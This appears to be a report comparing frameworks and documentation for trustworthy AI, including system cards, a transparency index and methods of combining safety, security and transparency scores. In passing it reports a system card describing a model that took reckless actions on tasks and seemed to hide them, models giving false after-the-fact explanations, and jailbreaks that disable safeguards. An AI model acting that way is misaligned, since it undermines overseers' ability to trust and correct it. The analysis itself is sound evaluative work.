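Developers make most of their disclosures in two kinds of document. A model card is a short account of what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), Red Hat's sequel to *Building Trust*, traces model cards to a 2018 proposal and describes machine learning specialists as their main readers. A system card covers the model and the product around it. Meta formalised the idea, arguing that risk arises from the whole system and not from the model alone.

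System cards generally have four kinds of content: the system's intended use, details of the model and its data, the results of evaluations, and known limitations and biases. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider the limitations perhaps the most useful part for an organisation adopting a system. If a card warned that a model often misreads dates, the hospital could have a person confirm every booking. (They also propose further fields, including identifiers for hazards.)

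Two Anthropic products show why a model card may not be enough. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A card that described only the model would be the same for both, even though they respond differently to some dangerous requests.

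The 2026 cards are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers, among other things, how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, whether it could speed up AI research, and how well it carries out cyberattacks. It also reports tests by METR, an outside evaluator. Some of the published results are unflattering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when the company tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

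These documents contain much more about how a system behaves than about how the company made it. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. The cards are also hard for anyone outside the field to read. Some readers depend on commentators such as Mowshowitz (2026), who goes through the November card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A hospital manager would probably need this kind of help, and a patient would need something different.

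Other developers have their own formats. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues surveyed them in 2025, OpenAI published system cards for its leading models, Google relied more on model cards, and Microsoft issued "Transparency Notes". Meta had 22 cards that explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. A buyer comparing two products may therefore find different information in their documents. Documentation for freely downloadable models is often worse. More than half the repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing these models, had incomplete documentation.

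### Claims that other people can check

A card is mostly the developer's own account. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 described a change in how the company graded a benchmark called BenchCAD, but the company had not yet made that change when it ran the tests. The mistake was apparently honest, and the company itself later published a correction, but a reader who had only the card could hardly have spotted the error.

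People who buy and run AI systems know they take a lot on faith. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and Britain. Ten described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance with the rules, and 11 described relying too much on good faith and assumptions. The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks, so the figures can't be generalized to the industry, but the complaint applies well to the hospital.

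A claim is checkable if someone other than the person who made it could discover that it was false. Suppose the publisher of the hospital's model claims that it answers 90% of a public set of medical questions correctly. If the publisher also releases the prompts and the grading code, the hospital can run the test again. If the publisher claims to have removed all patient records from the training data, the hospital cannot check this without seeing the data. An outside auditor who has seen the data can help, but the hospital then has to trust the auditor. Two participants in McCormack and colleagues' study said that auditors were under financial pressure to approve what they audited.

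Data provenance is meant to make more of a system's history checkable. A provenance record shows where a dataset came from and who changed it, when and how. At each step, someone can add a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. The record's author can also add a digital signature to show who vouches for it. Making the signature requires a secret key, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

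The same method works for a model. If the publisher signs the hash of the weights, the hospital can calculate the hash of its downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows that the copy is the one the key holder signed and that nobody has tampered with it since, but it is not evidence that the model gives correct doses.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues write that these records ensure that nobody has tampered with the data, but this holds only from the first hash onwards. If an attacker poisoned the data before anyone recorded it, or a supplier entered a false source, the signatures will still be valid. A signed record does establish who made a claim and exactly what they claimed, so the signatory cannot change it later without being noticed. Standards for such records were still unfinished when Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote in 2025.

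### Some difficult cases

The hospital has all of its model's weights, but still cannot tell from them why the model reads "the 3rd" as "the 30th". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes openness, meaning public access to the weights, from transparency, meaning public access to information. Open weights let outsiders test a model as much as they like and study its internals. Steinmetz and colleagues consider one method of studying them promising because it has identified parts of large networks that correspond to single concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But they expect that some tasks need more insight into the mechanism than current research can offer.

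Open weights also don't usually come with a full account of how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A hospital that downloads an open model can run its own tests on it, but may know no more about the training data than the customers of a closed model do.

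A second difficulty is that a full and honest card can describe a dangerous system. In April 2026 Anthropic published a detailed card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to make generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* also reports that the model on rare occasions took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. If the card is accurate, it gives readers good reason to be wary of the model. NIST writes that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system", but that depends on what people find out. Calibrated trust requires transparency to lower confidence in a system that deserves little trust.

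Explanations can also be clear but wrong. Suppose the nurse asks the assistant why it moved the appointment, and it replies that the patient wanted a later date because of her job. The message did mention her job, so the nurse finds the reply convincing, but the real cause was the misread date. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that large language models, the kind of model behind most chatbots, often give after-the-fact explanations that do not match the process that produced the output. The nurse now has information and a mental model, but both are false. A definition of transparency therefore has to require accurate information.

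The nurse can test the explanation by deleting the sentence about the patient's job, running the message through the assistant again and seeing whether the appointment still moves. If it does, the job was not the reason. She can also ask the assistant for something easier to verify, such as the words in the message that contain the requested date. Steinmetz and colleagues similarly argue that when systems write out their steps or retrieve documents before answering, people can double-check the answer, though they still can't see the mechanism directly.

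### Evidence of trustworthiness or part of it

These cases suggest an argument that transparency does not belong on the same list as safety and security. It runs as follows:

1. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that would justify relying on it for a given use.
2. Only the system's behaviour, in ordinary use and under attack, can justify relying on it.
3. Publishing or withholding information about a system does not change its behaviour.
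4. Therefore transparency is not part of trustworthiness.

Two identical copies of the hospital's assistant, one with a complete system card and one with no documentation, would make the same mistakes with the same messages. The hospital has good reason to choose the documented copy, but only because it then knows what it is getting. On this view, transparency is how people find out whether a system is trustworthy. Listing it beside safety and security would be like listing a bridge's strength and the engineer's report on that strength as two merits of the bridge.

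NIST agrees with much of this. It accepts that a transparent system may be inaccurate or insecure, and notes that an opaque system is hard to judge, especially as it changes over time. Wan and colleagues likewise describe transparency as "an instrumental good", meaning that it is valuable for what it helps people achieve.

Yet NIST includes "accountable and transparent" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, on the grounds that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, which presupposes transparency, and that people often need transparency to get redress when a system's output has harmed them. This reasoning challenges the second premise. Suppose two hospitals use assistants that postpone appointments by mistake equally often. The first hospital tells patients that software changed the booking and gives them a record of the change and a number to call, while the second sends only the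 new date. Patients have better reason to rely on the first hospital's assistant, because someone will have to answer for a mistake and can put it right.

The telephone line is a merit of the hospital, not of its assistant, and a defender of the argument could say the same of the notice. But an AI system includes its software and interface, so a system that keeps a log and sends notices behaves differently from one that does neither, and the third premise fails. Redress matters for many patients because it gets them treated, and the defender might say this is the only reason it matters. But a man whose heart attack followed a postponed appointment is still owed an account of who or what made the decision, even though he cannot get the lost month back.

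The argument therefore holds for only some kinds of transparency. Test results and descriptions of training data are mostly evidence about a system. Logs, notices and explanations of particular decisions can also provide evidence, but people are entitled to expect these from a system that makes decisions about them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what developers disclose is an index that researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have compiled since 2023. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. In the newest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The model itself, including its risks and the measures against them, is the subject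 of 30, and 36 concern its use after release.

The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

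| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original set |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Original set |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Revised set |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, ahead of Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that neither company shared anything about its models' training data, their risks or the steps it took to reduce those risks. Developers of open models scored higher on average, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish their models' weights, scored only 32 and 26.

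Much of the fall in the average from 58 to 41 could come from changes in the index. The researchers made several indicators stricter, introduced 55 new ones and kept only nine exactly as they were. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. More specific comparisons give better evidence of a decline. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years scored lower, although the new indicators affected them too. In 2024, OpenAI named its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74% to 30%, as Stanford CRFM notes. Some companies have probably become more secretive, but the averages don't show by how much.

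The scores partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, because they could disclose information that the researchers had no way to find. Wan and colleagues add that companies that did not prepare reports may also be less open in general.

The results on testing are the most relevant to a buyer. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results on release, and only IBM made its risk evaluation repeatable. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Overlap can inflate a score because the model may have seen the answers. Readers therefore have to take most of the evaluations on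 trust.

The index counts disclosures and does not establish whether they are true. IBM earned a point for publishing the results of its risk tests, and would have earned it even if the results had been terrible. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) sometimes gave companies credit for explicitly stating that they did not share the information. Its authors acknowledged that they could not see enough of the companies' operations to confirm that each had put forward its most important model. They also warned against equating transparency with responsibility, and noted that companies can learn to score well without revealing much of use.

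One advantage of counting disclosures is that anyone can look up a public statement and repeat the scoring, whereas checking 1,300 answers for accuracy would require access that companies rarely give. But the method leaves out anything a company tells its customers in private. A hospital might get detailed safety information under contract from a company with a low score. It might also download a model from a company with a high score and find nothing in the documents about how well the model reads dates.

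## How frameworks define and combine the properties

Frameworks that combine safety, security and transparency disagree about which properties to include, and few give a clear rule for turning separate findings into one decision. For example, a hospital may find that its AI assistant is well documented and hard to attack but sometimes tells people with chest pain to wait a month. The hospital then needs to know whether the two good findings can make up for the bad one.

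### Dependable computing

Computer engineers were working on this problem decades before anyone could download a language model. In 1980 two groups of specialists in fault-tolerant computing formed a joint committee to agree on basic terms. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), present the vocabulary that grew out of this effort. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, and give it five attributes:

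- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo repairs and modifications

Security shares availability and integrity with dependability and adds confidentiality. Safety is narrower in this scheme than in the ISO/IEC definition because it covers only catastrophes. If the hospital's assistant mistakenly postponed a flu vaccination, that would usually be only a reliability failure.

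The scheme explains accidents and attacks in the same way. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs if the error reaches the service that users receive. When the assistant reads "the 3rd" as "the 30th", the fault is in its weights, the error is the wrong date in its working memory, and the failure is the altered booking. An attack is a malicious external fault, and it can do harm only if a vulnerability, which is a fault already inside the system, lets it in.

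Avižienis and colleagues call a system secure only if it has confidentiality, integrity and availability at the same time. More generally, they combine attributes by setting a separate limit for each. A system's specification should state how often and how severely each attribute may fail, for given kinds of fault and a given setting. Some systems need no limit for some attributes. They accept that no system is perfectly safe or secure, and that attributes can conflict. They also report that engineers had not yet agreed on how to measure dependability and security.

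Transparency is not on their list. The closest attribute is accountability, a secondary one that requires a reliable record of who performed an operation. They do define trust, as accepted dependence, and they allow that people may accept it unthinkingly or unwillingly. On their view, an organisation trusts a system to the extent that it makes no provision for the system's failures. If the hospital has no staff who could take over the message line, it trusts the assistant a great deal, even if its managers say in a survey that they don't.

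### Seven frameworks for AI

The 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements, which the group considered equally important. One of them, "technical robustness and safety", includes security. The OECD adopted five principles for trustworthy AI in the same year and revised them in 2024. One covers robustness, security and safety together, and another covers transparency and explainability.

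NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others and "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside them, because it relates to them all. The list may change, since NIST's web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes version 1.0 as under revision. The page also mentions an April 2026 concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure. The White House called for the revision in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies that use the framework, the four core functions remain intact. The fairness characteristic looks more likely to change, given the deletions the plan calls for.

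The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the act treats as posing systemic risk.

Red Hat's 2024 paper has "Security, Safety and Transparency" in its title, but in its glossary Sidhpurwala and colleagues define AI trustworthiness by explainability, reliability and safety. They call AI safety a subset of trustworthiness but don't say this of AI security. They place security under "responsible AI", which in their scheme concerns how people develop and use AI. They say trustworthiness typically includes transparency as a principle, but the glossary has no definition of transparency. Red Hat's 2025 paper partly makes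 up for this by specifying what a transparent developer should publish.

The remaining two frameworks are the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, led by Sandia National Laboratories, and a scheme from the French defence and technology company Thales. In Thales' *Trustworthy AI* (2026), Genet, Roger and Engel arrange about two dozen principles under four pillars. They borrow most of their definitions from other organisations, including the EU expert group and the OECD.

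| Framework | Properties it names | Safety, security and transparency | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Human agency and oversight; robustness and safety; privacy; transparency; fairness; social and environmental well-being; accountability | Security means resilience to attack and is part of robustness and safety. Transparency means traceable decisions, explanations, and telling people that they are dealing with AI. | All seven are equally important, and users weigh conflicts in context |
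| OECD | Well-being and sustainability; human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk, even under misuse. Transparency lets people understand and challenge results. | The five principles complement one another and form a whole |
| NIST | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness | Safety is the absence of danger under defined conditions. Security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Transparency is available information. | Validity is necessary, the weakest characteristic limits the whole, and users balance trade-offs |
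| EU Code of Practice | Transparency; copyright; safety and security | Safety measures reduce systemic risks. Security protects the model from theft and unauthorised access. Transparency means documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. | Separate duties, with more for the most advanced models |
| Red Hat, by Sidhpurwala and colleagues | Security, safety and transparency in the title; explainability, reliability and safety in the glossary | Security failures are vulnerabilities and safety failures are hazards. Transparency has no definition. | Separate processes under one risk programme, with one card to record both kinds of flaw |
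| Maturity model, by Steinmetz and colleagues | Performance; bias and robustness; transparency; safety and security; usability | Safety prevents harm from the system, and security prevents harm to it. Transparency is the user's understanding. | A separate level for each, with no total |
| Thales | Validity and safety; security; transparency and explainability; responsibility | Safety prevents accidents and malfunctions. Security covers attacks, privacy and human oversight. Transparency gives the right people suitable information. | Four pillars on a base of tools, processes and company culture, with no score |

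The frameworks define security in fairly similar ways, but Thales uses the word much more broadly than the others. Their definitions of transparency differ more, as the earlier comparison of NIST and the maturity model showed.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat recommend "distinct yet parallel structures" for safety and security, but also warn that managing them separately will leave some risks unidentified. They seem to want two specialist teams that report to the same risk managers, which would reconcile the recommendation with the warning. They complain that NIST does not explain in enough detail how to combine the teams' work, and that the EU's AI Act is concerned only with safety. The second complaint goes too far, since the act also requires cybersecurity in high-risk systems.

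### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

The maturity model is the only one of the seven with a scoring scheme. An expert who knows the AI system first identifies its users and the target task, then gives the system a level from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

| Dimension | Level 1 (not addressed) | Level 2 (basic) | Level 3 (systematic) | Level 4 (comprehensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Nobody knows how well the system performs | Results exist for a similar task | Results exist for the target task, with an estimate of uncertainty | Results cover everything relevant, including how well people do their own work with the system |
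| Bias and robustness | No measurements | At least one measurement of each, and a list of the main sources of bias | Several measurements for the target task, and users know when to avoid the system | Measurements of every known kind, with estimates of the resulting error |
| Transparency | Surprises are common and nobody can inspect the mechanism | Users have a rough idea of how the system works | Users have an approximate but faithful idea | Users have an accurate idea and know the reasons for results |
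| Safety and security | No guardrails and no attention to security | Some guardrails, and protections that users cannot verify | Guardrails that have withstood test attacks, known sources of training data, and inputs that only trusted parties can see | Defences against even sophisticated misuse, and trusted parties who manage every known threat |
| Usability | No interface, or one for developers | A basic interface, with training or documentation | A tested interface with full documentation | An interface that adapts to each user |

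A system reaches a level only if it meets every requirement of that level, so strength on one requirement cannot make up for weakness on another. An assistant with excellent encryption but no guardrails gets level 1 for safety and security, and so does one with excellent guardrails but no encryption or other protection. A buyer cannot tell the two apart from the score alone, although the assessor can note any requirements of higher levels that the system meets.

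Steinmetz and colleagues try the model on two systems. One is ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4, as a source of answers about nuclear science for an analyst who checks whether countries are complying with nonproliferation agreements. It reaches level 3 for usability, level 1 for transparency and level 2 for everything else. GPT-4 had done well on general science questions, but the one public test that covered nuclear science, NuclearQA, had only 100 questions. ChatGPT could explain its answers afterwards, which counts towards level 2 for transparency, but it stayed at level 1 because OpenAI kept the weights private. OpenAI had hired or organised people to attack its models before release but had not published the explicit results, so the analyst would have to rely on the company's assurances.

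The other system is a group of PhaseNet models, which detect the arrival of earthquake waves in Italian ground-sensor recordings, offline rather than in live monitoring. It reaches level 3 for performance characterisation, level 2 for transparency and level 1 for the rest. Its training data are public, which is one requirement of level 3 for safety and security, but it gets level 1 there because it has no guardrails or protection against tampering. It gets level 1 for usability because users need to know Python.

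PhaseNet has a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05, which means that it misses about one arrival in five. It received level 3 because researchers tested it on the right kind of data and estimated how far the result could be off, not because its recall is good. Steinmetz and colleagues grade performance this way because even excellent systems make mistakes, and users need to know how often. A seismologist who knows that a fifth of arrivals are missing can look for them by other means. An untested model might miss only one in 50, but it would get level 1, and users wouldn't know how much to rely on it.

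So a high level for performance is no reason for the hospital to buy an assistant. An assistant that gets one reply in five wrong could reach level 3 if careful tests on patients' messages had established that error rate. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore suggest presenting the levels along with the performance results.

The five levels measure how much is known about a system for some properties and how good the system is for others. To reach level 3 for safety and security, a system has to prevent misuse, and for usability it has to have a good interface. If the hospital's assistant moved from level 2 to level 3 for performance, the hospital would know more about the same assistant, but the same move for safety and security would probably mean that somebody had improved it.

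Steinmetz and colleagues don't expect every system to aim for level 4, which they describe as aspirational for most. They suggest that developers and customers use the model to agree on the level a task requires for each dimension. They acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective.

### Averages, minimums and floors

The maturity model gives the hospital five levels but no total. The levels are only ranks, and there is no reason to average them as if the step from 1 to 2 were worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. An average also hides differences between dimensions. ChatGPT's levels average 2.0 and PhaseNet's average 1.6, but PhaseNet did better on the dimension that a seismologist would probably care about most.

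Combining scores would still be difficult on a better scale. Suppose someone could score safety, security and transparency from 0 to 1, and call the scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. There are at least three ways for the hospital to use them:

- the average, (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the three scores
- a required floor for each property, so that the hospital accepts a system only if *s*₁ ≥ *f*₁, *s*₂ ≥ *f*₂ and *s*₃ ≥ *f*₃

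Suppose the hospital is choosing between three assistants, and its floors are 0.90 for safety, 0.80 for security and 0.60 for transparency.

| Assistant | Safety | Security | Transparency | Average | Minimum | Meets the floors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | No |
| C | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Yes |

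A and B have the same average, although A is dangerous, because averaging lets a high score for one property, such as excellent documentation, offset a low score for another, such as bad medical advice. The hospital could reduce the problem by giving safety 80% of the weight and the other two properties 10% each, which lowers A's score to 0.35. But an assistant with 0.95 for safety and only 0.20 for both security and transparency would then score 0.80, even though an outsider could probably read patients' records.

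The minimum separates A from B, but it depends only on the worst score, so an assistant with 0.20 for all three properties would tie with A. The minimum also ranks B above C, because C's transparency is a little lower than any of B's scores. A hospital would be foolish to choose B for this reason, since C is much safer and its documentation is good enough. This ranking depends on counting 0.62 for transparency as worse than 0.70 for safety, but nobody has shown that the two scales are comparable.

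Setting a separate floor for each property avoids this comparison and does not require scores. The hospital could insist on no more than one dangerous reply in 100,000, no way for an outsider on the message line to read another patient's record, and a log entry for every change to a booking. Each requirement has its own unit and evidence. Requiring the lowest score to reach a pass mark is a special case in which every property has the same floor on a supposedly common scale.

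Floors have their own drawbacks. A system fails whether it misses a floor narrowly or by a lot, and the rule gives no way to rank the systems that pass. The hospital could rank those by their average scores, since none of them has an unacceptable weakness for an average to hide. Somebody also has to choose the floors, which should depend on how the system will be used. Similarly, the EU expert group ties the safety measures a system needs to the size of the risk, in a passage that Thales quotes.

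Red Hat's 2025 paper gives an example of floors in software. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose machine-readable system cards that an organisation's release software can check automatically. The software could block a release if the card names no security contact, if it lists a hazard without the status of a remedy, or if the guardrails have gone back to an older version. High test scores would not override the block. But most of these checks concern what the developer has recorded, so a card listing a serious hazard could presumably pass as long as the status was filled in. The hospital would need to add floors for the assistant's behaviour.

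### The weakest characteristic and the trade-offs

NIST appears to endorse taking the minimum of the properties when it writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". But it also tells organisations to balance the characteristics according to how they will use the system, since some will matter more than others and they rarely all apply in one setting.

Taken literally, these statements conflict. Suppose the hospital could switch to a model that raises interpretability from 0.40 to 0.60 but lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85. The system would rate higher by its minimum score, but at 200,000 messages a day, the hospital would send or draft 20,000 more wrong replies. Under NIST's advice to consider the context, the hospital could keep its current model, and it probably should.

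The minimum also gives odd results where a characteristic hardly matters. If the hospital used the same model to write canteen menus, nobody would need to know why it chose a dish, but an interpretability score of 0.10 would still make it count as deeply untrustworthy.

Both statements make more sense if each property has a floor. For patients' messages, the hospital could require at least 0.95 for accuracy and 0.40 for interpretability, and trade one against the other only above those levels. For menus, it could drop the interpretability requirement. A system that fell below any required floor would still fail as a whole, so the remark about the weakest characteristic is right on that point. NIST gives some support for this reading. It calls for human judgement in choosing "precise threshold values", and it regards highly secure but unfair systems and accurate but opaque ones as undesirable.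 But it never says that thresholds must be met before trade-offs are made.

The order matters most when no available system meets every floor. An organisation told to balance trade-offs may lower the floor that its preferred product failed. NIST does ask organisations to justify their trade-offs openly and to consider whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool at all. The hospital could make the temptation easier to resist by writing down its floors before it sees any results and keeping the option of having staff answer the messages.

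### Which properties belong on the list

None of these rules can protect the hospital from a weakness in a property it left off the list. Security, safety and transparency are a reasonable place to start, since all seven frameworks include them in some form. The hospital has to check each one differently, by watching the assistant in ordinary use to judge its safety, attacking it to judge its security, and examining documents and logs to judge its transparency. A busy hospital is also more likely to finish checking a short list than Thales's two dozen principles.

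Steinmetz and colleagues surveyed 12 earlier accounts of trust and recorded the factors in each. Reliability and transparency appeared in seven, security and privacy in four, safety in three and fairness in two. These counts do not single out security, safety and transparency, and they give no support to a list that includes safety but omits reliability. They are weak evidence about which properties belong, though, because several of the accounts concern what makes people trust a machine, or one another, rather than what makes an AI system worthy of trust.

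Reliability is the most serious omission. An assistant that answered every message with "A member of staff will read this soon" would endanger nobody if staff did read the messages soon. It would also be easy to secure and understand, but useless for drafting replies. NIST makes validity and reliability the base of its scheme for a similar reason, and Thales calls validity the foremost principle of any AI deployment. Red Hat's own glossary includes reliability in its definition of trustworthiness. The EU Code of Practice has more reason to omit it, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know how reliable the model will be in every product built on it. That reason does not apply to the hospital, which can test its own product.

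One could argue that the short list of security, safety and transparency already covers the other properties. Unreliable medical advice is unsafe, a leak of private messages is a failure of confidentiality, and unfair treatment is a kind of harm. Thales places fairness under validity and safety, and privacy under security. Red Hat counts biased decisions as a safety hazard.

This works for only some failures. If the hospital used patients' messages to advertise private treatment to them, it would violate their privacy without breaching security, because the hospital would have authorized the people reading the messages. Transparency might not help either, since the hospital could disclose the practice on page 40 of its terms. What Red Hat counts as a hazard depends on a declared scope, so the publisher of the assistant's model could exclude mistakes with messages from patients who write in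 a second language by declaring that the model is not meant for them.

Absorbing one property into another can also hide a failure within an acceptable total. Suppose the hospital requires that no more than 2% of the assistant's replies be wrong, and exactly 2% are. The error rate could be 1% for the nine-tenths of patients who write in their first language and 11% for the others. The assistant would meet the safety requirement while being 11 times as likely to give a wrong reply to patients in the second group. This is the problem with averages again, but within a single property. The hospital can solve it by setting a limit for each group, and it then matters little whether it classes the limit as a fairness or a safety requirement.

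The medical-device makers' neglect of cybersecurity suggests that headings affect what people remember to check. Thales's security pillar lists human oversight after cybersecurity and privacy, so a security team using it might test every defence against outsiders but never ask whether a nurse can stop the assistant from cancelling an appointment. Teams could also overlook security itself if they use a framework that does not name it, such as Red Hat's definition of trustworthiness or Thales's 2019 TRUE AI scheme, which is built on transparency, reliability, explainability and ethics.

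Security, safety and transparency are therefore not enough for the hospital's message line. The hospital should first establish that the assistant does the job, then set separate requirements for privacy and for fairness between groups of patients, because the assistant reads personal messages from people who write in very different ways. For the canteen menus, the hospital could reasonably omit the privacy and fairness requirements, though it would still want the assistant to get the allergens right.

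## How the properties support and undermine one another

A hospital that sets separate requirements for the safety, security and transparency of its AI assistant may find that meeting one makes another harder to meet. Suppose it programs the assistant to lock out anyone whose message looks like an attack. Outsiders will have more trouble extracting patients' records, but the assistant may also lock out a man with chest pain who pastes in a page of garbled readings from his heart monitor. Other measures improve two properties at once, and some improve one without affecting the others.

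### Four relations

Engineers met this problem earlier in pipelines and other industrial plants. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, use four relations between safety and security that they credit to Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou. All four occur in the hospital's assistant:

- Conditional dependency means that one property relies on the other. The filter on the assistant's replies stops dangerous advice only while outsiders cannot switch it off.
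- Mutual reinforcement means that improving one property improves the other. If a nurse has to confirm every changed booking, she can catch both misread dates and changes that an attacker caused by prompt injection.
- Antagonism means that the two conflict, as when the assistant locks out the man with chest pain.
- Independence means that neither affects the other. Encrypting the backup copies of patients' messages frustrates thieves but has no effect on how often the assistant gets a dose wrong.

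Transparency can support both safety and security. A log of bookings helps a nurse find mistakes and an engineer find intruders. Transparency can also depend on security. A hospital can use the publisher's digital signature to check that its copy of the model's weights is genuine, but only if nobody can forge the signature.

The textbook example of antagonism is a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) applies this example to one method of analysis after another. A door that needs a key from outside but opens freely from inside removes most of the conflict. The hospital could likewise send suspicious messages to a nurse instead of locking out the sender. Antagonism is often a fault of a particular measure, and a better one may avoid it, though it can bring its own weakness. Kolb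 and colleagues mention intruders who set off a fire alarm to release a safety lock, and an attacker could similarly flood the nurse with suspicious messages.

Li and Hankin try to make the relations exact. They list conditions that count as safe and unsafe, and define a system's safety degree, *Δa*, as the number of safe conditions it meets minus the number of unsafe ones. Its security degree, *Δe*, works the same way. If *Δa′* and *Δe′* are the degrees after someone adds a new measure, the measure has conflicting effects when one degree rises and the other falls:

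*Δa′* > *Δa* and *Δe′* < *Δe*, or *Δa′* < *Δa* and *Δe′* > *Δe*

In one hypothetical example, a pipeline's pump and valve must switch off when a sensor detects abnormal pressure. If an attacker jams the connections that carry the command, a backup reflex can still switch off the pump and valve. A security patch then closes a vulnerability but accidentally blocks the reflex, which removes the last protection against an accident.

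Counting conditions gives each one the same weight, so a patch that satisfied two trivial safety conditions but violated a vital one would appear to make the pipeline safer. Li and Hankin also count a change as mutual reinforcement if one degree rises and the other stays the same. By that rule, encrypting the hospital's backups counts as reinforcing safety, even though it leaves safety unchanged.

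Nobody seems to have a much better method. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 formal methods for analysing safety and security together, and found that none had introduced constructs for how the two interact or new metrics for how they depend on each other. One obstacle is that engineers combine the probabilities of accidents and attacks differently. Suppose a harmful booking can happen in two ways, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If these are independent accidents, the chance of at least one is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28. Attack analysts use the larger number, 0.2, in effect assuming that the attacker chooses the best route. Some methods merge accidents and attacks into a single diagram. This lets engineers keep their existing tools, but Kolb and colleagues point out that it makes it impossible to study trade-offs between the two.

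*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers had studied how security affects safety much more often than how safety affects security. They had also concentrated on harmful interactions and scarcely analysed potential synergies, so the large number of published conflicts is weak evidence that the two properties usually conflict.

### Security as a precondition of safety

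The best-known claim about the three properties is that a system cannot be safe unless it is secure. The argument for it is short:

1. Safeguards prevent people from using an AI system to cause harm.
2. An attacker can disable safeguards that lack protection.
3. Therefore safety against misuse requires security.

Much evidence shows that attackers can disable safeguards. Qi and colleagues cite attacks that bypass the safety training of language models, and others that defeat the filters on their inputs and outputs. Safety engineers in older industries also mostly accept that safety depends on security. In the survey *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), which received 95 responses to its questions on the subject, respondents agreed with this, though 7% disagreed that safety requires "ultimate IT security".

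Those 7% have a point, because the argument supports only a limited kind of security, in which attackers cannot disable the safeguards that matter. Other breaches may be harmless. For example, an outsider who reads the assistant's hidden instructions has breached confidentiality, but the filter may work as well as before. The hospital can also use safeguards that no message can switch off, such as having a nurse read each draft. If a jailbreak gets a dangerous draft past the filter, the nurse can still delete it.

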